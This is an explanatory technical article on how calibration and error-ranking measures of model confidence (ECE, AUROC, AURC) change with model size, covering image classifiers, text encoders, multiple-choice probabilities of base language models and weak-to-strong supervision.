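# How the calibration and error-ranking quality of model confidence change with model size

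## Confidence, calibration and error ranking

In machine learning, a model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the answer is right. Image classifiers produce such numbers when choosing a label, and language models can produce them in several ways. People use the numbers to decide which answers to accept, which to send to a human, and which to use to train another model.

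A model's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. It *ranks errors* well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact values. It is not obvious how either property changes with model size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) found that image classifiers became worse calibrated as they got deeper and wider, whereas *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) found that language models became better calibrated with size on multiple-choice questions. These properties matter in practice because some training schemes have a small model label data for a larger one and use the small model's confidence to tell its good labels from its bad ones.

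### Where the number comes from

The most direct source is the output layer of a classifier. For each option *k* the network computes a real number, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and it serves as the confidence in the top choice. The same measure works for a language model answering a multiple-choice question, using the probabilities that the next token (piece of text) is "A", "B" or "C". Confidence in a longer answer combines the probabilities of all its tokens, usually by averaging their logarithms, because multiplying the probabilities would make every long answer look improbable.

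A second source of confidence is agreement among samples. An evaluator asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the share of replies that give the same answer as the confidence score. This method works without access to the model's internals, but it requires many runs per question.

One can also train a separate predictor of correctness, often a small extra output layer or "head". Kadavath and colleagues trained a head to output P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, using questions on which they had already checked the model's sampled answers. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to estimate whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations at the answer's last word. Both methods need some labelled questions, though these may come from a different test than the one of interest.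 P(True), also from Kadavath and colleagues, needs no training. One shows the model an answer it has proposed, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "True".

Finally, the model can write a figure in its reply ("73%") or hedge in words. Stated confidence is appealing largely because it takes almost no extra computation and works through any text interface. By contrast, 16 of the 27 confidence methods in the benchmark *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) require the model's internal states, so they work only on models with open weights.

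These signals can differ for the same answer, so *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures output probabilities, agreement, stated numbers and verbal hedges separately. Researchers have not settled which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons of stated and internal confidence with conflicting results, and shows that which one looks better can depend on the measurement method even when the answers are the same. A claim that "confidence improves with size" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of confidence was measured.

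### How to measure calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration, in the definition of Guo and colleagues, is

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test can check this at every value of *p*, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the result. With *n* answers in *M* bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$,

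$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where acc is the share of right answers in a bin and conf is the mean confidence there. Zero is ideal. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence misses accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

A model's ECE can change with the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of answers in each. Small differences in ECE between papers are therefore weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

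### How to measure error ranking

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a simpler meaning than its name. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. If *R* is the set of right answers, *W* the set of wrong ones, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ their sizes,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\Bigr)$$

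where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i* and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Confidence that carries no information about errors scores 0.5, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

The other common measure is the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of answers kept and risk is their error rate. It is based on a common use of rankings, dropping the lowest-ranked answers. To compute it, one discards answers one by one, least confident first, and averages the error rates of the answers that remain at each step. Lower is better. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give the example of an image classifier that errs on 29% of its test images but on only about 6% of the half it is most confident about.

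Even a perfect ordering does not bring AURC to zero, because the errors must be included as coverage approaches 100%. For an overall error rate *r*, the best attainable value is approximately $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, or roughly 0.05 for the classifier just described. Geifman and colleagues therefore subtract this optimum and call the remainder the excess AURC. An excess AURC of zero means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

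The Brier score, another common measure, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It depends on calibration, ranking and accuracy, so a better Brier score does not by itself show which of them improved.

### Ten answers, three models

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. Three models each answer ten questions. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and gets six right. Model B also gives every answer 0.9 but gets nine right. Model C gets six right, with a confidence of 0.9 on those six and 0.8 on the four it gets wrong.

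| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Excess AURC | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

All ten of A's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.3. With ten bins of equal width, C's answers fall in two bins. The six answers at 0.9 are all right, a gap of 0.1, and the four at 0.8 are all wrong, a gap of 0.8, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. (If one wider bin held both groups, ECE would be 0.26.) For AUROC, C has 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher confidence in all of them, while every such pair in A and B is tied.

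Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish its one mistake from its correct answers. Model C has the worst calibration of the three, yet keeping only its answers at 0.9 leaves no errors. Neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. However, if calibrated confidence varies from answer to answer, higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, so its AUROC must exceed 0.5. Calibrated confidence is useless for ranking only when it is the same for every answer, as B's is. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case of a balanced yes-or-no problem. Its output matches the base rate, but any threshold treats all cases alike.

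A and B could easily be a small model and a large one. Neither can rank its errors, but B's AURC is a quarter of A's because B makes fewer mistakes. B's AURC is even slightly lower than C's. C does better than B on excess AURC, but that measure still depends partly on accuracy. When confidence carries no information, AURC equals the error rate *r*, and excess AURC is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which shrinks as *r* falls for any error rate below about 63%. If excess AURC falls as model size increases, that is therefore weak evidence of better ranking unless AUROC also rises.

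Tied confidence values can also distort AURC. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), an early implementation treated answers with equal confidence as if they had a definite order. Under that procedure, Model A could score anywhere from 0.11 to 0.74, depending on the order of its answers in the file. The problem affects models that often repeat the same confidence value, such as those that write "90%" after nearly every answer.

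### Rescaling repairs calibration and leaves the ranking alone

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to every confidence *c* leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged but can change ECE. For any two answers *i* and *j*, $g(c_i) > g(c_j)$ exactly when $c_i > c_j$, and ties stay ties. AUROC depends only on these comparisons. AURC depends on the error rate among the answers retained at each cut-off, and a cut-off on *g(c)* retains the same answers as a corresponding cut-off on *c*. ECE can change because it compares the confidence values themselves with accuracy. Shen (2026) proves this result in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*.

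The standard example is temperature scaling. On a single confidence figure it computes

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

with one adjustable number, the temperature *T* > 0, which one fits on answers whose correctness is known. A temperature above 1 pulls confidence towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes it towards the extremes. For Model A, a temperature of about 5.4 turns every 0.9 into 0.6. ECE falls from 0.3 to zero, and AUROC stays at 0.5.

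Platt scaling adds a shift, $\hat{c} = \sigma(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b)$, and also preserves the order if *a* is positive. The shift matters for Model C because its confidence in wrong answers must fall from 0.8 to near zero, and temperature scaling cannot move a confidence value across 0.5. With *a* = 10 and *b* = −17.9, Platt scaling maps 0.9 to 0.98 and 0.8 to 0.02, and ECE drops from 0.38 to about 0.02.

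The proof depends on the recalibration function being strictly increasing. Isotonic regression, another common recalibration method, fits a step function, so all answers on the same step are tied. In Shen's tests, it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, which lost some of the ranking.

Temperature scaling, as Guo and colleagues apply it to classifiers, divides all the logits by *T* before the softmax. This never changes the order of the options *within* a question, so accuracy stays the same. It can change the order of confidence *between* questions, but only when there are three or more options. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At *T* = 1 the first input has the higher confidence, 0.576 against 0.512. At *T* = 3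 the second does, 0.428 against 0.411, because the higher temperature raises the probability of the second input's weakest option by less than it raises the combined probability of the first input's two lower options.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) uses this effect by tuning the temperature to minimise AURC instead of calibration error, but the gains are usually small. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three image classifiers, ECE improved consistently but excess AURC barely changed. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced excess AURC the most. This fits the proof, since averaging over networks, unlike rescaling, adds new information about each input.

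Anyone with a few hundred labelled answers can repair much of a model's miscalibration afterwards, but fixing poor ranking requires a different confidence signal or a different model. When studying the effects of size, a poor AUROC in small models is therefore a more serious finding than miscalibration.

### What "size" stands for

A model's size is its parameter count, the number of values set during training. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters. Size seldom varies alone, because developers usually train larger models on more data, and larger models usually answer more questions correctly. In the Qwen2.5 family, for instance, Shen measured accuracy of 33.7% for the 0.5B model and 91.8% for the 14B model on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to isolating size with four models of 0.8B to 52B parameters, each trained on 850 billion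 tokens (words or pieces of words). These models could still differ in accuracy, which is hard to avoid with any experimental design.

Calibration depends on accuracy, which makes every trend in calibration harder to interpret. From Model A to Model B, ECE drops from 0.3 to zero only because accuracy rises to match the confidence figures, which stay the same. A larger model can therefore look better calibrated even if its confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones no better than before.

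### Small models as supervisors

In weak-to-strong supervision, a less able model (the weak supervisor) labels the training data for a more able one (the strong student). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for a future in which humans have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They train a small model on true labels, use it to label new examples, and train a large model on those weak labels. They also train another copy of the large model on true labels, as a ceiling for the student's performance. The student often outperforms its supervisor, presumably because it already has much of the relevant knowledge and training on the weak labels only needs to bring it out.

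Burns and colleagues measure how much of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling the student closes, where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a stricter measure, *recovery*, which is the student's gain from training on weak labels divided by its gain from training on true ones. Both gains are measured from the student's performance before this training. In one of their experiments, a 13B student started at 73.8% accuracy, reached 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, and would have reached 81.2% with true ones. Recovery is therefore 12%, but the formula of Burns and colleagues gives 83% because the 1B supervisor scored only 43.1%.

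Weak labels contain errors, and the supervisor's confidence can help find them. How the confidence is used determines how good its calibration and error ranking need to be.

The least demanding use of confidence is to sort the weak labels by it and keep only the top *n*, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues do. Only the order matters, so calibration is irrelevant. The result is measured by *purity*, the share of the kept labels that are correct. When six of the ten labels from each model in the example are kept, C has a purity of 100%, despite having the worst ECE. B averages 90% and A averages 60%, which match their accuracies because their labels are tied in confidence and choosing among ties is the same as drawing at random.

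Miscalibration does affect a fixed threshold, which accepts too many labels when confidence is too high and too few when it is too low. Someone who keeps every label with confidence of at least 0.7, expecting at least 70% of them to be right, will keep all ten of C's labels, four of which are wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) uses a similar cut-off but applies it to the student: the strong model is trained on its own answer where its P(IK) exceeds 0.8, and on the weak label elsewhere.

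Training on soft labels also requires the supervisor's probabilities to be well calibrated. A soft label gives the student those probabilities, such as 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", while a hard label gives it only "yes". The usual training loss is lowest when the student reproduces the 0.9, so the student learns the supervisor's overconfidence along with its answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's calibration error and concludes that the weak supervisor must itself be well calibrated.

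Weighting the loss by confidence keeps every label in the training set but makes confident ones count for more. This requires more than a ranking but less than full calibration, because the relative sizes of the weights matter, while multiplying them all by the same constant would do little harm. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), a small model judges which of two replies is better, and each example is weighted by 2(*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the model's probability for the reply it prefers. A judgement at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, four times the 0.2 given to a judgement at 0.6. If the supervisor is overconfident and its judgements at 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, they get four times the weight they should. Afzali and colleagues describe the weight as well calibrated, but the formula only guarantees that it lies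 between 0 and 1. Whether it matches the supervisor's actual accuracy has to be tested.

Ranking alone cannot determine how large a fraction of labels the top-fraction method should keep. If confidence is calibrated, the average confidence of the kept labels gives their expected accuracy. Otherwise, one has to check a sample of them against true labels, which weak supervision is meant to make unnecessary.

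## Image and text classifiers of different sizes

The belief that larger networks are worse calibrated comes from image classifiers. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held for the much larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer LeNet, designed in 1998, had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer ResNet, a standard design in 2017, had an ECE of 16.5%. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

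These two networks differ in more than size, so Guo and colleagues also varied size within one design. They trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters (learned pattern detectors) per layer, then 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters. Adding layers or filters tended to reduce errors but raised ECE substantially.

### How a large network becomes overconfident

The explanation lies in the training loss. For an example whose true class is *y*, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to *y*. In terms of the logits,

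$$-\ln p_y = \ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_j)}\Bigr)$$

The network classifies the example correctly when $z_y$ is the largest logit, but the loss is still above zero. Multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 then widens every gap $z_y - z_j$ and lowers the loss without changing any answer. A network large enough to classify nearly all its training examples correctly can therefore keep reducing its training loss just by becoming more confident.

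Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the logit of the class it chooses is always 2 higher than the other. Its confidence is 0.88, and the loss on each correct answer is 0.13. Doubling the logits raises confidence to 0.98 and cuts that loss to 0.02, so training pushes the logits up. But on new examples the network might be right only 80% of the time, and doubling the logits raises the loss on each wrong answer from 2.1 to 4.0. The average loss on new examples then rises from 0.53 to 0.82, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 8 percentage points to 18.

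Guo and colleagues saw this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, the test loss rose even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%, which means the network's probabilities became much less reliable. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration, even well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved what causes the miscalibration, but if inflated logits are the main cause, temperature scaling should remove most of it. It did, lowering the ResNet's ECE to 1.3%, compared with 2.0% for LeNet after the same treatment.

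Logistic regression is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so excess capacity is not the only cause of overconfidence.

### Newer image models

The trend weakened with the next generation of designs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them with an architecture first developed for language, were among the best.

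Within most model families, larger models still had slightly higher ECE on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had a lower error rate (11.8% vs. 19.4%) but a higher ECE (1.7% vs. 1.0%). The tendency remained after temperature scaling, so uniformly inflated logits cannot fully explain it.

It is also small enough for the choice of bins to matter. Using many bins leaves few images in each, which biases ECE upwards, especially for less accurate models. For BiT, a family of large ResNets, Minderer and colleagues found that the relation between accuracy and ECE could be positive or negative depending on the number of bins.

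The size effect reversed under distribution shift, when the test images differed systematically from the training images. Minderer and colleagues used copies of ImageNet with blur, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. At high severity, the larger models in most families were better calibrated, especially after temperature scaling. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) found the same trend in image models trained first on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on the task. The models' ECE on shifted data fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

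Architecture affected calibration more than size did. At any given accuracy, ViTs were better calibrated than BiT models of every size tested, from 26 million to 937 million parameters. More pretraining data did not close the gap either. The smallest BiT model had an ECE of about 1.8% whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the decisive factor is whether a network uses convolutions, which scan an image with small local filters, but they reached this view mainly by ruling out size and pretraining.

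### Error ranking in 523 classifiers

These papers dealt mainly with calibration. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) also measured error ranking, in 523 published ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. Across all the classifiers, ECE was almost uncorrelated with parameter count, and AUROC was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (correlation 0.03).

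Within families, the correlations were often strong but differed in sign. The table gives rank correlations with parameter count for some of the larger families. They run from −1 to 1, and a positive value means larger models do better.

| Family | Models | Error ranking (AUROC) | Calibration (−ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
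| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |

Galil and colleagues list 43 families. Ranking improves with size in 25 of them and calibration in 26, close to an even split. In 27 families, one improves with size while the other worsens. Many families contain fewer than ten models, so their individual coefficients are noisy, but the two also move in opposite directions in nine of the 15 families with at least ten models.

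The model with the best AUROC (0.885) was a large ViT, while the best-calibrated ViT, with an ECE of 0.5%, was a tiny one. But two small ViTs, with 22 and 36 million parameters, had higher AUROC than Plex L, a much larger ViT designed to give good uncertainty estimates.

Higher accuracy also did not guarantee a more useful ranking. EfficientNet-V2-XL had the worst AUROC of all 523 models. It was more accurate overall than one mid-sized ViT, but no confidence threshold could raise its accuracy above 95% on the images kept. The ViT's accuracy exceeded 95% whenever the threshold kept less than half of the images.

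The two XCiT rows suggest that the training recipe can determine the sign of the correlation between size and ranking quality. Distillation, which trains a network on another model's output probabilities, turned a strongly negative correlation into a mildly positive one. Galil and colleagues could not explain why some ViTs did so well. Pretraining, the optimiser and image augmentation did not distinguish the good training recipes from the ordinary ones.

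### Underconfidence in recent models

More recent results are harder to interpret because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones. ConvNeXt, a newer model, was more accurate than an older ViT (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% against 3.8%). This resembles the 2017 trend, except that the newer models were underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

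An underconfident model can look robust because distribution shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which moves the model closer to calibration. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Minderer and colleagues had already seen such an improvement in one family and suggested label smoothing as the cause. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the true label to the others during training, which lowers confidence on all inputs. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned their models on medical images, calibration again worsened as errors increased, as it usually does. They compared generations of models, not sizes within a family, so their results do not overturn the earlier findings on size.

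*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared smaller and larger versions of models that answer questions about medical images, ranging from 2 billion to over 30 billion parameters. The larger version was better calibrated in eight of 15 comparisons and worse in seven. This near-even split resembles the one among the ImageNet families, although these models generate text and are not ordinary classifiers.

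### Fine-tuned text encoders

Larger text classifiers are not always worse calibrated either. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested two small networks without a pretrained transformer, with 0.4 and 4 million parameters, and two pretrained encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, with about 110 million each. An encoder turns a text into numbers that a small output layer can classify. When the test data resembled the training data, the larger of the two small networks had higher ECE on all three tasks, but the pretrained encoders had lower ECE than both small networks on two of them. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a sentence, for example, the small networks had ECEs of 6.0% and 7.0%, against 2.5% for BERT and 1.8% for RoBERTa. The encoders also differ from the small networks in pretraining and architecture, so this comparison doesn't isolate the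 effect of size.

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, better separated size from other factors. They fine-tuned five BERT models that shared an architecture and pretraining data but ranged from 4 million to 110 million parameters. The table shows some of their ECEs in per cent. In SST-2, the model judges whether a film review is positive. In SNLI and MNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI draws on different kinds of text from SNLI, so testing an SNLI-trained model on it measures calibration under distribution shift.

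| Layers / neurons per layer | SST-2 | SNLI | SNLI to MNLI | SNLI to MNLI, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 128 (4M parameters) | 4.5 | 2.6 | 19.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 / 256 | 7.1 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 / 512 | 7.6 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 6.8 |
| 8 / 512 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 15.4 | 6.9 |
| 12 / 768 (110M parameters) | 8.1 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

Without distribution shift, the smallest model had lower ECE than the largest on four of six tasks, though the difference on SNLI was negligible. Under shift, the largest model was much better calibrated, unless training used label smoothing, in which case the smallest was the best calibrated. The advantage of large models under shift therefore seems to depend on how training controls overconfidence. Parameter count alone is also a poor guide to calibration. ALBERT has only 12 million parameters because its 12 layers share the same weights, but it was about as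 accurate as the largest BERT model and had lower ECE on five of the six tasks.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to larger models, testing the base and large versions of five encoders (about 110–140 million and 335–350 million parameters). On familiar data, the large versions had slightly higher ECE, except on the sentence-continuation task, where they were clearly better calibrated. Under shift, the large versions had lower ECE.

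### What decides the direction

Larger classifiers are usually both more confident and more accurate. If they are overconfident, calibration improves with size only when accuracy rises more than confidence. Dan and Roth's results include both improvement and worsening. The confidence changes given here are calculated by adding ECE to accuracy, which equals average confidence if all the miscalibration is overconfidence. On SST-2, accuracy rose by about 11 points from the smallest model to the largest and confidence rose by about 14, so calibration worsened. For models trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, accuracy rose by 22 points and confidence by only 10, so calibration improved.

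A classifier's overconfidence depends first on its capacity relative to its training data. A network that fits its training set almost perfectly also tends to be almost certain of its answers to new examples, so its overconfidence can approach its error rate. Guo and colleagues' 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100 but only 4.6% on CIFAR-10, which has as many images but only ten categories and is much easier. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) likewise cites excess capacity as the cause of overconfidence in a BERT classifier fine-tuned on 20 Newsgroups, a set of fewer than 20,000 documents. According to *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), pretraining language models is different because the dataset is not the bottleneck, and larger models can use their capacity to learn more.

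Pretraining can make a classifier more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data, before it has been trained on many labelled examples. This is consistent with the strong results of BERT and RoBERTa under distribution shift. But fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) found that a pretrained encoder was well calibrated at predicting missing words, and argues that ordinary fine-tuning makes it lose the features responsible for that calibration.

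Longer training tends to have the same effect as greater size. When Minderer and colleagues pretrained one BiT model for longer, its error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6% and its ECE rose from 1.9% to 2.8%. Comparisons between sizes therefore depend partly on when training stops. Dan and Roth chose the number of passes through the data by accuracy. In Guo and colleagues' training run, choosing by accuracy would have favoured a network whose probabilities had already begun to get worse.

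## Multiple-choice probabilities of pretrained language models

The belief that larger language models are better calibrated comes mainly from the probabilities that base models give to multiple-choice options. A base model is trained only to predict text, before any instruction tuning. It can answer multiple-choice questions without training on labelled examples of the task, so unlike the classifiers, it has no small labelled dataset to overfit.

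### From next token to confidence

To get a confidence, an evaluator writes out the question, lists the options with letters, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Other tokens also get some probability, because a text can continue in many ways. The evaluator therefore usually divides by the letters' total. If $p_k$ is the raw probability of letter *k*, the confidence in the top choice is

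$$c = \frac{\max_k p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

For example, if A, B, C and D have raw probabilities of 0.03, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.01, the confidence in B is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

The probabilities that a model gives the answer letters often add up to far less than 1. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried four prompts on base models with 8 to 109 billion parameters. On average, the letters got 59% of the probability when the prompt ended in "The correct answer is", but only 16% when it asked for the letter between special tags. Raw probabilities therefore partly measure how well the model has picked up the answer format. Dividing each letter's probability by the total improved calibration considerably for a 24B Mistral model. But for the 27B base version of Gemma 3, none of the four letters was among the 20 most likely tokens on any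 of 25,316 questions, with any of the four prompts.

Dividing by the total also means the confidence compares the listed options only with each other, so on a four-option question it cannot fall below 25%, even if the model has no basis for choosing.

### Larger models, lower calibration error

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They left out smaller models because these did poorly on many of the tests. Their main tests were MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, and the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection. They computed ECE from the top choice only.

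Kadavath and colleagues found that ECE on BIG-bench fell as the models grew, and that calibration improved with size in almost all the other cases they tried. The largest model was well calibrated even on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for the models, and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. They credit the BIG-bench collaboration with showing earlier, on a wide range of models, that calibration improves with size.

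Calibration depended on the question's format. It was good only when the model saw the options before answering. Without them, the model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability for one wording does not necessarily mean the model doubts the answer. Calibration was also worse in BIG-bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and requires the model to write one out in full.

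Few-shot prompting, which puts solved questions before the one to be answered, also improved calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was usually good without solved questions but better with five.

Replacing the last option with "none of the above" was the most harmful change. Accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply and calibration became much worse, even for the 52B model, which chose the new option too rarely. Twenty worked examples did not fix this. Using "none of the above" properly requires a model to judge whether any of the other options is right, rather than just find the most plausible one.

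But the larger models judged single answers fairly well in a true/false format. Kadavath and colleagues asked separately whether each question's correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong option were true or false. Calibration again improved with size, and the 52B model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The trouble with "none of the above" therefore seems to be partly a bias against that option. The true/false test is also easier in one respect, because a random wrong option may be less tempting than the most tempting of three. P(True) applies the same format to a model's own answers.

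### Calibration and accuracy

One finding of Kadavath and colleagues suggests that higher accuracy alone does not explain the larger models' lower ECE. Across the BIG-bench tasks, they saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE, although both improved with model size. (They rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero on every task.)

If a model were about 80% confident on every task, its ECE would be near zero on tasks where it got 80% right and about 50 percentage points on tasks where it got 30% right. Accuracy and ECE would then be strongly related. They were not, so confidence must have been lower on the harder tasks. This comparison is between tasks, so it cannot show how much of the improvement between models came from accuracy. To measure that, one would want models that differ in size but not in accuracy.

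### Parameters and training length

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used Pythia, a series of eight base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. Pythia's developers also saved copies of each model during training, so Zhu and colleagues could vary model size and training length separately.

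On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, all eight finished models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Yet ECE fell with every increase in size, because the models' confidence moved into a lower and narrower range, not because of higher accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they cannot do. There is a less flattering explanation. A guesser is right 25% of the time however confident it is, and its confidence is never below 25%, so its ECE is just its average excess confidence:

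$$\text{ECE} = \bar{c} - 0.25$$

where $\bar{c}$ is its mean confidence. Such a model can be overconfident but never underconfident. If it typically splits its probability 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, with no relation to which option is right, its ECE is 0.20. With a flatter split of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, ECE is 0.05. The second model is better calibrated, but it knows no more answers than the first, and its confidence is just as useless for finding errors. Pythia's improvement on MMLU is real, and it may consist of little more than this flattening.

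Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on two kinds of text prediction, using 100,000 samples for each. The first was predicting the next token of ordinary text, the task the models were pretrained on. Even the smallest model was already well calibrated on this task, and ECE stayed below 0.1 at every size and changed little from the smallest model to the largest. The second was predicting the first token of a name or other entity in a Wikipedia passage, which requires factual knowledge. Accuracy and calibration both improved more clearly with size on this task.

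To study training length, they tested the 1.4B model at points between 256 and 143,000 training steps. On MMLU, longer training, much like greater size, kept lowering ECE but barely raised accuracy. For the image classifiers, by contrast, longer training and greater size had both tended to make calibration worse. On ordinary text, the model became well calibrated early in training, and its ECE stayed low while accuracy continued to rise.

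The exception was the last checkpoint of the 1.4B model, whose ECE on MMLU rose. Zhu and colleagues suspect overfitting but had no later checkpoints to test this. The original LLaMA models also included some outliers from the size trend, but calibration improved steadily with size in LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (the last of which is instruction-tuned).

### Whether the trend continues in current models

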